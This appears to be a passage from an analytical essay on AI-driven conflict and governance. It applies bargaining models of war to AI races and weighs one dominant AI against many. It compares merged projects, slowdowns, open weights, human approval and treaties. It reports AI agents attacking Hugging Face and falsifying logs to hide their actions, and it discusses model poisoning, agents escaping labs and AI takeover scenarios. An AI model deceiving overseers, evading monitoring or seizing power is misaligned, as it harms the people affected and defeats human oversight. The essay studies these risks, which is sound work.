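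A declining side does better by fighting now than by waiting if its chance of winning will fall by more than the two sides' combined losses from war. In the example, its chance falls by 0.3 and the losses add up to 0.2. If each side lost 0.4, as it might in a nuclear war, the declining side would rather wait. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* warns that superintelligence might remove this protection by letting one side disable the other's ability to retaliate.

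The rising side could also make peace more attractive by giving the declining side more before the balance of power shifts. Suppose the stake yields a steady income, and the declining side receives all of it until the shift. If it then gets 20% of what remains, peace is worth as much to it as war, 0.3, when an eighth of the total value arrives before the shift, because 0.125 + 0.2 × 0.875 = 0.3. If it then gets nothing, 30% of the total value has to arrive before the shift. A shift that takes decades leaves plenty of time for these transfers. But if the shift takes a year and the stake is control over the long-term future, almost none of the value arrives early enough.

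Fearon's example of a preventive motive is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared that Russia's army would soon be much stronger. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but everyone could see it would have no reason to keep the promise later. Fearon doesn't think this caused the war by itself, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but it made them more willing to risk war.

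AI makes the problem worse because the shift in power could be total. Ordinary treaties hold partly because other countries punish those who break them. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* puts the chance that a country which develops superintelligence alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage at more than 50%, and nobody could punish a country with such an advantage for breaking a treaty. The post notes that if the country could guarantee to share the benefits, its rivals would have a far better option than nuclear war, but it can't guarantee this. The prospect of a singleton can therefore lead to war, even though a singleton would end wars of this kind once established.

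### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that fears falling behind can sabotage its rival's AI project, a less drastic step than war. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to do this and think the threat of it could keep the peace. They reason that a rival's superintelligence endangers a state's survival whether or not the rival keeps control of it. Superpowers therefore won't tolerate a large disadvantage, and each will act to disable a project that threatens to create one. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They also warn that if the United States tried to win outright with a secret crash programme, this would typically lead to extreme escalation.

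*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes the threat of sabotage as one regime that could govern AI, and possibly the default. Sabotage might start with cyberattacks or with poisoning a model (corrupting it during development) and escalate to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. Ideally no sabotage would occur, because each country would hold back its own projects to avoid provoking the others. States have often sabotaged rivals' military technology, so the sabotage part of the prediction is easy to believe.

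In the worked example, suppose attempting sabotage lowers the declining side's outcome by 0.02 and, if it succeeds, preserves a peaceful share of 0.4. If it fails, the declining side has no time to try anything else and gets a share of at most 0.2. Sabotage therefore leaves that side with 0.38 if it succeeds and at most 0.18 if it fails, so it beats war's 0.3 only if it works more than 60% of the time. Sabotage that takes few resources can replace a war, but a state that doubts its hackers will succeed may launch missiles without trying sabotage first.

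The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker than the name suggests. Nuclear retaliation follows an obvious attack, but a government would have to sabotage a rival's AI project before the danger was complete, based on a guess about what the rival's computers were doing. That guess would be poor because algorithms are hard to observe from outside. The two governments would also need a shared idea of which projects go too far, which is difficult when a data centre that serves ordinary customers can also train a dangerous successor.

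Sabotage also only delays a rival. A company can restore its model from an offline copy, and a country can put its next data centre underground. The attacker then has to strike again, perhaps harder. Each strike might look like the start of a larger war to the side that suffers it, which gives that side a reason to escalate first. MAIM seems a plausible description of what frightened states would do, but a much less reliable way to keep the peace for decades. If it did work, it would keep the world multipolar by preventing any one power from becoming dominant.

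### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China are the two states most likely to face this problem, and in 2026 they began to talk about it. In September, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that they had just held their first AI dialogue. After President Xi visited Washington that week, both governments announced that the dialogue would continue in November and that they would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese one uses "AI".

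The planned US-China AI incident channel would mostly help with private information. If an AI agent escapes from an American laboratory and shuts down a hospital in China, the Chinese government needs to know quickly whether this was an accident or an attack. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. The other experts VOA interviewed expected the governments to notify each other of incidents but not to agree on joint rules for AI in general.

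Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), Trump announced afterwards that they would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but he gave no details. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI shouldn't take major military action on its own. This goes further than the November 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons.

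It is hard to tell how much the US and Chinese leaders agreed on. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the commitment appears in no written statement from the talks. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. It is also unclear whether a commander who approves a machine's recommendations in two seconds would count as human involvement.

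None of this addresses the commitment problem, since neither side has offered a way to bind itself not to use a decisive lead. Competition also continued. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that in the week of the Shenzhen meeting the US government moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips.

The bargaining model suggests that such restrictions could raise both the United States' chance of winning and the risk of war. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, told a panel that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He thinks this makes cooperation harder. China's belief may also make war less likely, because a state that expects to catch up has no reason to risk a preventive strike. Restrictions that convinced China it would fall permanently behind could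 create that reason.

### Conflict after one power has won

A singleton can enforce deals between its departments or provinces by punishing whichever side cheats, which removes most of the commitment problem between them. But nobody can enforce the singleton's own promises. Suppose a province rebels and the ruler offers an amnesty if the rebels disarm. Once they have disarmed, the ruler can punish them anyway. Like the declining side in the worked example, the rebels may therefore prefer to go on fighting, even though both sides would be better off if the amnesty held.

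Concentrating power also makes the top position more valuable. Suppose a coup has a 5% chance of success, and the plotters lose 4% of the world's resources whether or not it succeeds. If two equal powers share the world, a successful coup in one of them gains half of the world's resources. The expected gain is 2.5%, which is less than the loss, so the coup isn't worth attempting. Under a singleton, a successful coup gains everything, so the expected gain rises to 5% and the coup becomes worth attempting. A singleton made of identical copies with the same goals would have much less to fight over internally than one run by ambitious people, although the copies' goals can diverge.

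People might also resist an AI that had taken over. If they had a 2% chance of overthrowing it, and the AI would lose the equivalent of 1% of all resources by fighting, peace would be possible, but the AI would concede at most 3% of the resources to avoid a fight. If the AI were still growing stronger, people couldn't count on keeping even that share, and their best time to fight would be immediately.

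Fearon notes that small nations have sometimes fought wars they expected to lose, as Finland may have done against the Soviet Union, to gain a reputation for being hard to conquer. This makes less sense under a single dominant power, because the reputation could only deter that same power later.

Some opponents could hurt a singleton without any hope of replacing it, because destroying things is often easier than ruling them. Suppose a small group hides a weapon that could destroy a tenth of everything the singleton values, and demands a fiftieth in exchange for not using it. The singleton would lose much less by giving in than by suffering the attack, but giving in encourages other groups to try, and five such concessions would add up to the same loss as the attack. A singleton that expects many such demands may decide never to give in. If a group has committed itself to carrying out its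 threat and wrongly expects the singleton to give in, it attacks and nobody gains. Clifton worries about this kind of outcome. It could be especially bad if the singleton cared about others, since the group might threaten to create great numbers of suffering minds.

A singleton could make such threats rare by searching for weapons and watching people closely, which is much easier for one power than for ten that hide their weapons from each other. Once it was secure, it would probably reduce the total amount of conflict, though mainly through surveillance that could do great harm itself.

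### If AI systems bargain well

The argument so far assumes that several AI powers would have trouble making deals, but they might not. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* argues that advances in AI give researchers a growing opportunity to build tools that help people cooperate. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* proposes lie detection as a remedy. Good lie detection would let a leader prove that he meant to keep a treaty. In the example with private information, it would let B prove that its cost of war was low, and A would then ask for less. The post also suggests building AI that refuses to help its own country disempower others. A rising power with such a system could make the promise that the worked example rules out, if rivals could inspect the system and its owner couldn't secretly retrain it.

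Another way to prevent war is for the rising side to share the source of its power. Fearon points out that a rising state may have a reason to give away some of its new strength to avoid being attacked, and that European states used to compensate one another for gains in territory. In the worked example, peace becomes possible if the declining side's later chance of winning is at least 20% instead of 10%, because it could then get 0.3 by waiting. This assumes that the later bargain is as favorable to the declining side as possible. If the rising side instead drove the hardest bargain it could, any later chance of winning below the original 40% would leave the declining side worse off than war now.

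Chips suit this kind of deal better than land does. According to Fearon, disputes over strategic territory lead to war only if even the smallest possible transfer greatly changes the odds of winning, as handing over a commanding hilltop might. Computing power comes in small units, so two sides could adjust the balance a few racks at a time. This does not work if the advantage lies in a secret algorithm, because whoever receives a copy has all of it.

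A better ability to make binding commitments can also lead to conflict. A system that can bind itself to keep a treaty may also be able to bind itself to fight unless it gets 60% of the stake. If two systems do this before either learns of the other's commitment, they will fight even though both would have accepted an even split. Committing first is an advantage, so systems could rush to make threats before thinking them through. Rules of fair division that all the systems accepted in advance would help, but each system would favour the rules that suited it.

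If AI systems bargain well, a single dominant power would prevent little conflict, and attempts to become one would add a risk of war. It would prevent much more conflict if they bargain badly, but the race to become dominant would then also be most dangerous. Several powers could avoid this problem by agreeing to form a single power together, but only if they can already make binding promises, which would also make a single power less necessary.

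There is very little evidence about which of these worlds is more likely. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 cooperated on a large scale, and VOA, citing Reuters, reports that they tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs. But they all ran on models from one company and took part in the same exercise, so they had little to bargain over. A better test would give systems from rival companies opposed goals, something valuable to divide and a damaging way to fight over it. Researchers could then take away the systems' means of enforcing a deal and see how many deals survived.

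## Is one dominant power safer than many, and do measures against one danger feed the other?

A single dominant power could prevent some wars and shield people from competition, but only if it cared about them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that people would be safer with many superintelligent systems than with one. In their thought experiment, each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned with humanity. If one system defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that it is aligned, but if a very large number survive, about a tenth of them will be. Out of a thousand systems, the number aligned would nearly always be between 80 and 120.

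### Ten draws or one

If only ten systems survive, and each independently has a 10% chance of being friendly to people, the chance that at least one is friendly is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

But the ten chances probably aren't independent. AI companies train their systems with similar methods on much the same text, and they hire each other's staff. A hidden flaw in a common training method could make every system unfriendly. Suppose there is an 80% chance that all ten are bound to turn out alike and a 20% chance that they are independent. The chance of at least one ally is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.65, or 21%. The nine extra systems now add 11 percentage points instead of 55.

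Nobody knows the real correlation, but there is some evidence that AI companies have similar problems. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at his own company. He thinks every leading company should act as if the attack had been its own failure. This is a fairly damaging thing for a chief executive to admit. But AI systems can misbehave in similar ways without sharing a goal, so this evidence doesn't justify a figure as high as 80%.

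### How many allies would people need?

One friendly system out of ten might not be able to protect anyone. The table shows the chance that people get enough friendly systems, depending on how many they need.

| Friendly systems needed, out of ten | All ten independent | 80% chance of a shared fate | One ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 65% | 21% | 10% |
| At least two | 26% | 13% | 10% |
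| At least three | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| At least five | 0.2% | 8% | 10% |

Ten systems are better than one if people need one or two allies, and worse if they need three or more.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that a few allies could help a great deal, because small states often gain influence by joining coalitions. The nine unfriendly systems would also have different aims, so some of them might seek the friendly one's support. If two systems were evenly matched, help from even people with little power might decide which one won.

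On the other hand, the nine could agree to divide everything among themselves, as the systems in Critch's flash economy do. The friendly system may also be weaker than the rest, because alignment puts extra constraints on it, and it might become much less useful as an ally over time. If it started with 10% of all resources and fell behind at the same rate as the careful company that kept human approval, it would have 4% after ten years and less than 2% after twenty.

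The number of allies needed also affects whether companies should share their safety methods. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which other companies adopt one company's good practices. This should make each system safer, but it also makes the systems more alike. Suppose that sharing raises each system's chance of being friendly from 10% to 20% but means that either all ten are friendly or none are. People then have a 20% chance of ten allies and an 80% chance of none. If one ally is enough and the systems would otherwise have been independent, sharing lowers the chance of having enough allies from 65% to 20%. If the systems were already likely to fail together, sharing lowers that chance only from 21% to 20% when one ally is enough, and raises it in every other row. So sharing seems right for companies whose methods are already similar.

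### Subtracting the risk of war

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that humanity might end up as a "civilian casualty" of a long war between AI systems, in which case having allies among them wouldn't help. If people need only one ally and the ten systems are independent, having many is still better than having one ruler as long as the chance of such a war is below 85%, because 0.65 × 0.15 is about 0.10. If the systems are probably either all friendly or all unfriendly, the threshold falls to about 52%, and if people also need two allies it falls to about 25%. These two lower thresholds are a bit too low, since ten friendly systems probably wouldn't fight each other.

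People would find out only once whether a single ruler was friendly, whereas a war between several powers could happen in any year. If the risk is 1% a year, the 65% chance of surviving with an ally falls below 10% after about 186 years, and the 21% chance falls below 10% after about 74. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that under some assumptions it would be safer to take the risk once, with a single ruler. But a ruler that starts out friendly could change, so that risk may recur too.

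### Time to be careful, or chances to try again

The thought experiment gives each system a 10% chance of being friendly whether or not it has rivals. That is doubtful, because competition affects how much care developers take. A single project could stop others from racing and spend as long as it needed on safety. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. If extra time raised a single system's chance of being friendly from 10% to 40%, one dominant system would be much better than ten rushed systems that would probably all be friendly or all be unfriendly, though still worse than ten rushed systems whose outcomes were independent.

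Competition could also gradually make friendly AI systems less friendly. Millidge makes this point on his blog, Beren, even though he thinks several powers are more likely than one. A single friendly ruler would face no such pressure. But nothing would force a ruler without rivals to be careful, so it might choose to neglect safety even though it had the resources for it.

Millidge's main argument for having many AI systems rather than one dominant one is that people could learn from failure. He thinks the alignment researchers of 2015 would almost certainly have failed to align GPT-4, a 2023 language model, without seeing it or its predecessors. Trial and error with earlier models produced methods that worked reasonably well. If the first of several systems turns out badly but hasn't taken over, people can do better with the second and third. Millidge compares an unfriendly system to a criminal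 in a mostly law-abiding society, whom the others can usually contain.

Whether several powers are safer than one depends on how reliably they can contain an unfriendly system. Suppose the first system has a 10% chance of being friendly, the second 20% and the third 30%, because people learn from each attempt. If the other powers contain an unfriendly system 80% of the time, the chance of reaching a friendly one within three attempts is 38%. If they contain it only 30% of the time, the chance is 17%. A single project could also learn from weaker systems, but nobody could stop its strongest system if that one turned out to be unfriendly.

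Having many systems therefore looks safer than having one if they fail independently, if defence is easy, and if people need only a few allies. The systems companies are building now don't clearly meet the first condition, and nobody has shown that the other two hold.

### Measures that keep the world divided

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend measures that make a single winner less likely, such as better defences, limits on every AI project's resources, harsher consequences for a failed attack, and keeping each system unsure whether it is ahead. They point out that anyone who prefers a single power can reverse the recommendations.

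Millidge points out that good defences that stop an unfriendly system from disabling its competitors also stop a friendly system from disabling unfriendly ones. Anyone who expects a single ruler to be bad has a reason to race, since a close competitor leaves the leader less time to win. That reason holds only if racing doesn't make the systems themselves less safe, and it probably does.

Close competition also drives gradual disempowerment, so preventing a single winner can make the slower danger worse. The main policy proposals differ in how much they worsen that danger and in how much power they give to a few people.

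### One merged project

A government could merge its leading AI companies into one national project, or several governments could run one together. The project would have no domestic rivals to race, so it could spend more time on safety.

A merged project would also have a longer lead. Suppose the second-best company is two months behind the leader and the nearest foreign rival is eight months behind. An attack takes five months and a defence takes one. Before the merger, the second company can defend itself in time, because its defence is ready after three months. After the merger, the nearest rival is the foreign one, whose defence would take nine months to be ready. This may be fine if the merged project's system is aligned. If it isn't, the merger has removed the only system that could have stopped it.

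A merged project does less to prevent gradual disempowerment than its supporters might hope, because it reduces the number of companies that build AI but not the number that use it. A coffee roaster would still lose customers to a competitor with an automated manager, even if both bought their software from the government. The project could refuse to sell systems for some kinds of decision, but its government would have little reason to deny itself those systems.

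The clearest drawback is concentration of power. Whoever controls the project controls the country's most capable AI systems, which is what the planners of an AI-enabled coup would need. A project run by several governments would spread that control, but each government would have to trust the others not to copy the systems and leave.

### A slower pace for everyone

A coordinated slowdown keeps several developers in place and has all of them wait. In July 2026, staff at several leading companies signed a statement about such a slowdown. Fortune (2026) reported that they weren't asking anyone to slow down yet, but wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for doing so.

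On 12 September, Amodei went further, proposing that outside evaluators work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

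Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued, arguing that the companies broke competition law by agreeing to slow down together, though each was free to slow down alone (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The board that couldn't legally agree with its competitors to restore human meetings faced the same problem. Amodei had foreseen it and asked the government to mediate talks between the companies about slowing down, or at least allow them.

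A laboratory can legally slow down alone, but this achieves less because its competitors carry on. A report that Fudan University summarises therefore calls for well-funded laboratories in several countries to pause under the same conditions, with checks.

Amodei published a second essay on 30 November, which asked for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026) lists his five principles:

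- Companies assess the risks of a leading model before they train it, use it internally or release it, and they disclose serious incidents.
- A government body or an approved third party tests and audits the models, and the authorities can block training, internal use or release.
- Independent evaluators work inside the companies.
- Companies wait about 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve the next one.
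- Companies meet safety and security standards that rise with a model's abilities.

The waiting period is the most direct way to slow recursive self-improvement. Suppose each generation of models takes three months to build and immediately helps to build the next. A company then builds four generations a year, or about two with a 75-day wait between them. The wait also reduces a three-month lead from a full generation to just over half of one. If the rule binds everyone, it gives people time to examine each model and makes it harder for one system to pull ahead.

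Anthropic has begun a much weaker version on its own. It is testing a 14-day wait, and it has moved the start of the main training run for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. A leader that delays alone loses some of its lead, which makes a single winner less likely. But if a careless company takes the lead, the world may be no safer.

These measures do less to prevent gradual disempowerment. A slower frontier postpones the day when AI can replace nearly everyone, which gives governments time to prepare, but six weeks, or even a year, is short compared with the time it takes to redesign a tax system. None of the five principles limits what a bank, an army or a tax office may hand over to models already on sale.

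Critics worry most about who benefits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous, but he notes that Amodei's company is winning the race and doubts that the industry should police itself. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, calls the November plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb fixed costs that small ones can't. A $20 million audit would cost 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but all the revenue of one that earns $20 million. Amodei's rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier, which answers much of this objection. However, the rules would also leave out smaller models that anyone can download and alter, which worry safety advocates.

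Withholding models could also concentrate power, though less obviously. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies can no longer safely release their best internal models. If the companies keep using those models internally, a few thousand people will have tools that nobody else has. Amodei's plan partly accounts for this, since it covers internal use as well as release. A rule that covered only public release would widen the gap between those people and everyone else.

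People disagree about whether the government could act now. The AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, thinks the United States could already require its companies to slow down with little preparation. A reader of its blog replied that no existing law allows this and that Congress is too slow to pass one in time. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) describes other obstacles, including competition with China, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump. By early December, Congress hadn't passed a law.

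### The White House accord

In September, Mascellino's (2026) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported a voluntary agreement between Trump and six AI companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers: each company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the company's board oversees the results. There is no common auditor or standard method of testing.

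At a meeting with government officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) adds that they will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

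The accord is mostly about AI systems that misbehave. For example, companies are supposed to make sure their models don't break into other people's computers. Audits could catch early signs of a takeover if the auditors are good and the companies act on what they find. But a company that ignores its auditor faces no legal penalty under the accord, and a company under commercial pressure has a reason to pick a lenient auditor.

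The accord has almost no bearing on gradual disempowerment, in which the systems do as their owners ask. It also wouldn't stop an owner from using an obedient system to gain power, except perhaps where that involved hacking or weapons that the companies already monitor. If the auditors reported publicly rather than only to the board, outsiders could at least see what the leading companies had built.

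### Giving the models away

A developer can publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run and change the model. Followers then get the leader's work for free and lag less far behind, which makes a sudden unipolar takeover less likely. Outsiders can also look for flaws that the developer's own tests missed.

Open release doesn't provide many independent draws, however. If ten thousand companies run copies of one model, that counts as a single draw in the thought experiment, because any hidden flaw in the model is in every copy. Some users will retrain their copies, which makes them more varied, but retraining can also remove safeguards. Nobody can recall a model once strangers have downloaded it. If attack is easier than defence, one malicious or careless user could do a great deal of damage.

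The effect on gradual disempowerment is probably bad. Cheap, capable AI lets more companies automate sooner, so a company that keeps people in charge faces more competitors that don't. A government that later wanted to reverse course couldn't turn off the copies. But citizens with their own AI systems would depend less on advice from a company or a ministry.

Open release of AI models should reduce the concentration of power, though less than it first appears to. If a citizen with one chip and a company with 100,000 run the same model, the citizen gains a good adviser, but the company can run 100,000 times as much of the model and use it as a workforce.

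### Keeping people in decisions

Rules that require a person to approve important decisions directly counter gradual disempowerment. If every loan refusal, arrest and dismissal needs a human signature, institutions still need people, who can object or refuse. The rules have to apply to everyone, or those who follow them will lose ground to those who don't. They also require enough staff to review each decision properly. A clerk who handles 400 automated decisions in an eight-hour shift has just over a minute for each, and will probably sign them all.

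Such rules can also make a takeover harder, because a system that needs approval to move money or equipment has to deceive somebody. But they can slow down defenders, while an attacker that has escaped human control doesn't wait for approval. Suppose an attack takes ten days, and the defender starts four days later and needs five days. The defence is ready a day before the attack. If human approvals add two days, it is ready a day late. A sensible rule would let systems take reversible defensive steps at once, such as disconnecting a network, and have people review them afterwards.

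How a requirement for human approval affects the concentration of power depends on who has to approve. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has called for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, has endorsed it. A dictator who personally commands a million obedient drones would satisfy that principle. If an attack order needed the agreement of fifty officers who could each refuse, the same drones would be much less useful for a coup.

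### A treaty that someone enforces

An enforced treaty could do more than any national law, because it would remove the fear that a rival country will ignore the rules. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and his co-founder Greg Brockman have proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, with each company proving its safeguards before it crosses the next threshold. If governments could verify compliance, such limits would make a sudden takeover less likely everywhere.

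Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein advise keeping each system unsure whether it is ahead, and inspections would reduce that uncertainty. Their advice assumes that the systems can't bargain. If the systems or their governments can, openness probably helps more than it hurts. Inspectors could also report only whether a project had crossed a limit, without revealing which project was ahead.

Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while maintaining export controls on AI technology. The controls may give China a reason to negotiate, or they may convince it that a treaty would keep it in second place. A state that doubted the treaty could resort to sabotage.

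Most proposed treaties concern the training of powerful models and would affect gradual disempowerment only indirectly. A treaty could also cover how AI is used, for instance by requiring human judges or limiting how much of an army may be automated. Countries could then keep people in charge without falling behind one another. These rules would be much harder to verify than a limit on data centres, since an inspector would have to find out who really makes decisions inside a foreign ministry.

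Enforcement needs a body that can inspect and punish. If that body were strong enough to stop any country, it might become a singleton in Bostrom's sense. A narrow mandate, inspectors from rival countries and short terms of office would make it less likely to abuse its power, but also slower to act.

### Helping against both dangers, or only one

The entries below assume that each measure works roughly as intended.

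| Measure | Sudden takeover | Gradual disempowerment | Concentration of human power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One merged project | Less racing, but nobody to stop a failed system | Little change among companies that use AI | Much worse under one government, less so under several |
| Coordinated slowdown | Less likely if developers use the time for safety | Slower, but only a delay without other rules | Worse if leaders write the rules or keep better models to themselves |
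| White House accord | Slightly less likely, if auditors are strict | Almost no effect | Little effect |
| Open release of weights | One system is less likely to pull ahead, but dangerous users are harder to stop | Probably faster | Lower, though owners of many chips still have the advantage |
| Human approval of decisions | Harder, unless approval slows the defence | Slower if everyone must comply | Lower if many people must agree |
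| Enforced treaty | Less likely in every participating country | Slower only if the treaty covers how countries use AI | Depends on who controls the enforcer |

A binding slowdown together with rules requiring human approval looks like the best way to address both dangers. The slowdown would limit what the strongest systems can do, and the approval rules would limit what everyone else hands over to weaker ones. Evaluators embedded in AI companies would help enforce the slowdown, and could also track this handover by recording how much of a company's own research its AI systems direct.

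Bounded goals, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest, might also help in both cases. A system that gains nothing more after reaching a certain target has much less reason to conquer the world or to grow at any cost. But a company whose system stops at a moderate profit may lose to one whose system always seeks more. Bounded goals therefore need a common rule, as human approval does.

Merging projects concentrates power, whereas publishing weights spreads it, and which is the greater mistake depends on how far apart the developers are. When the leaders are weeks apart and cutting corners, a merger reduces the pressure to do so, while open release adds to it. When one company is two years ahead, a merger around it makes its lead more secure, and open release is one of the few things that could close the gap quickly. The gap can change within months, so the right policy may change from one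 year to the next. Nobody can take back published weights, but governments could break up a merged project, at least while people still ran it.
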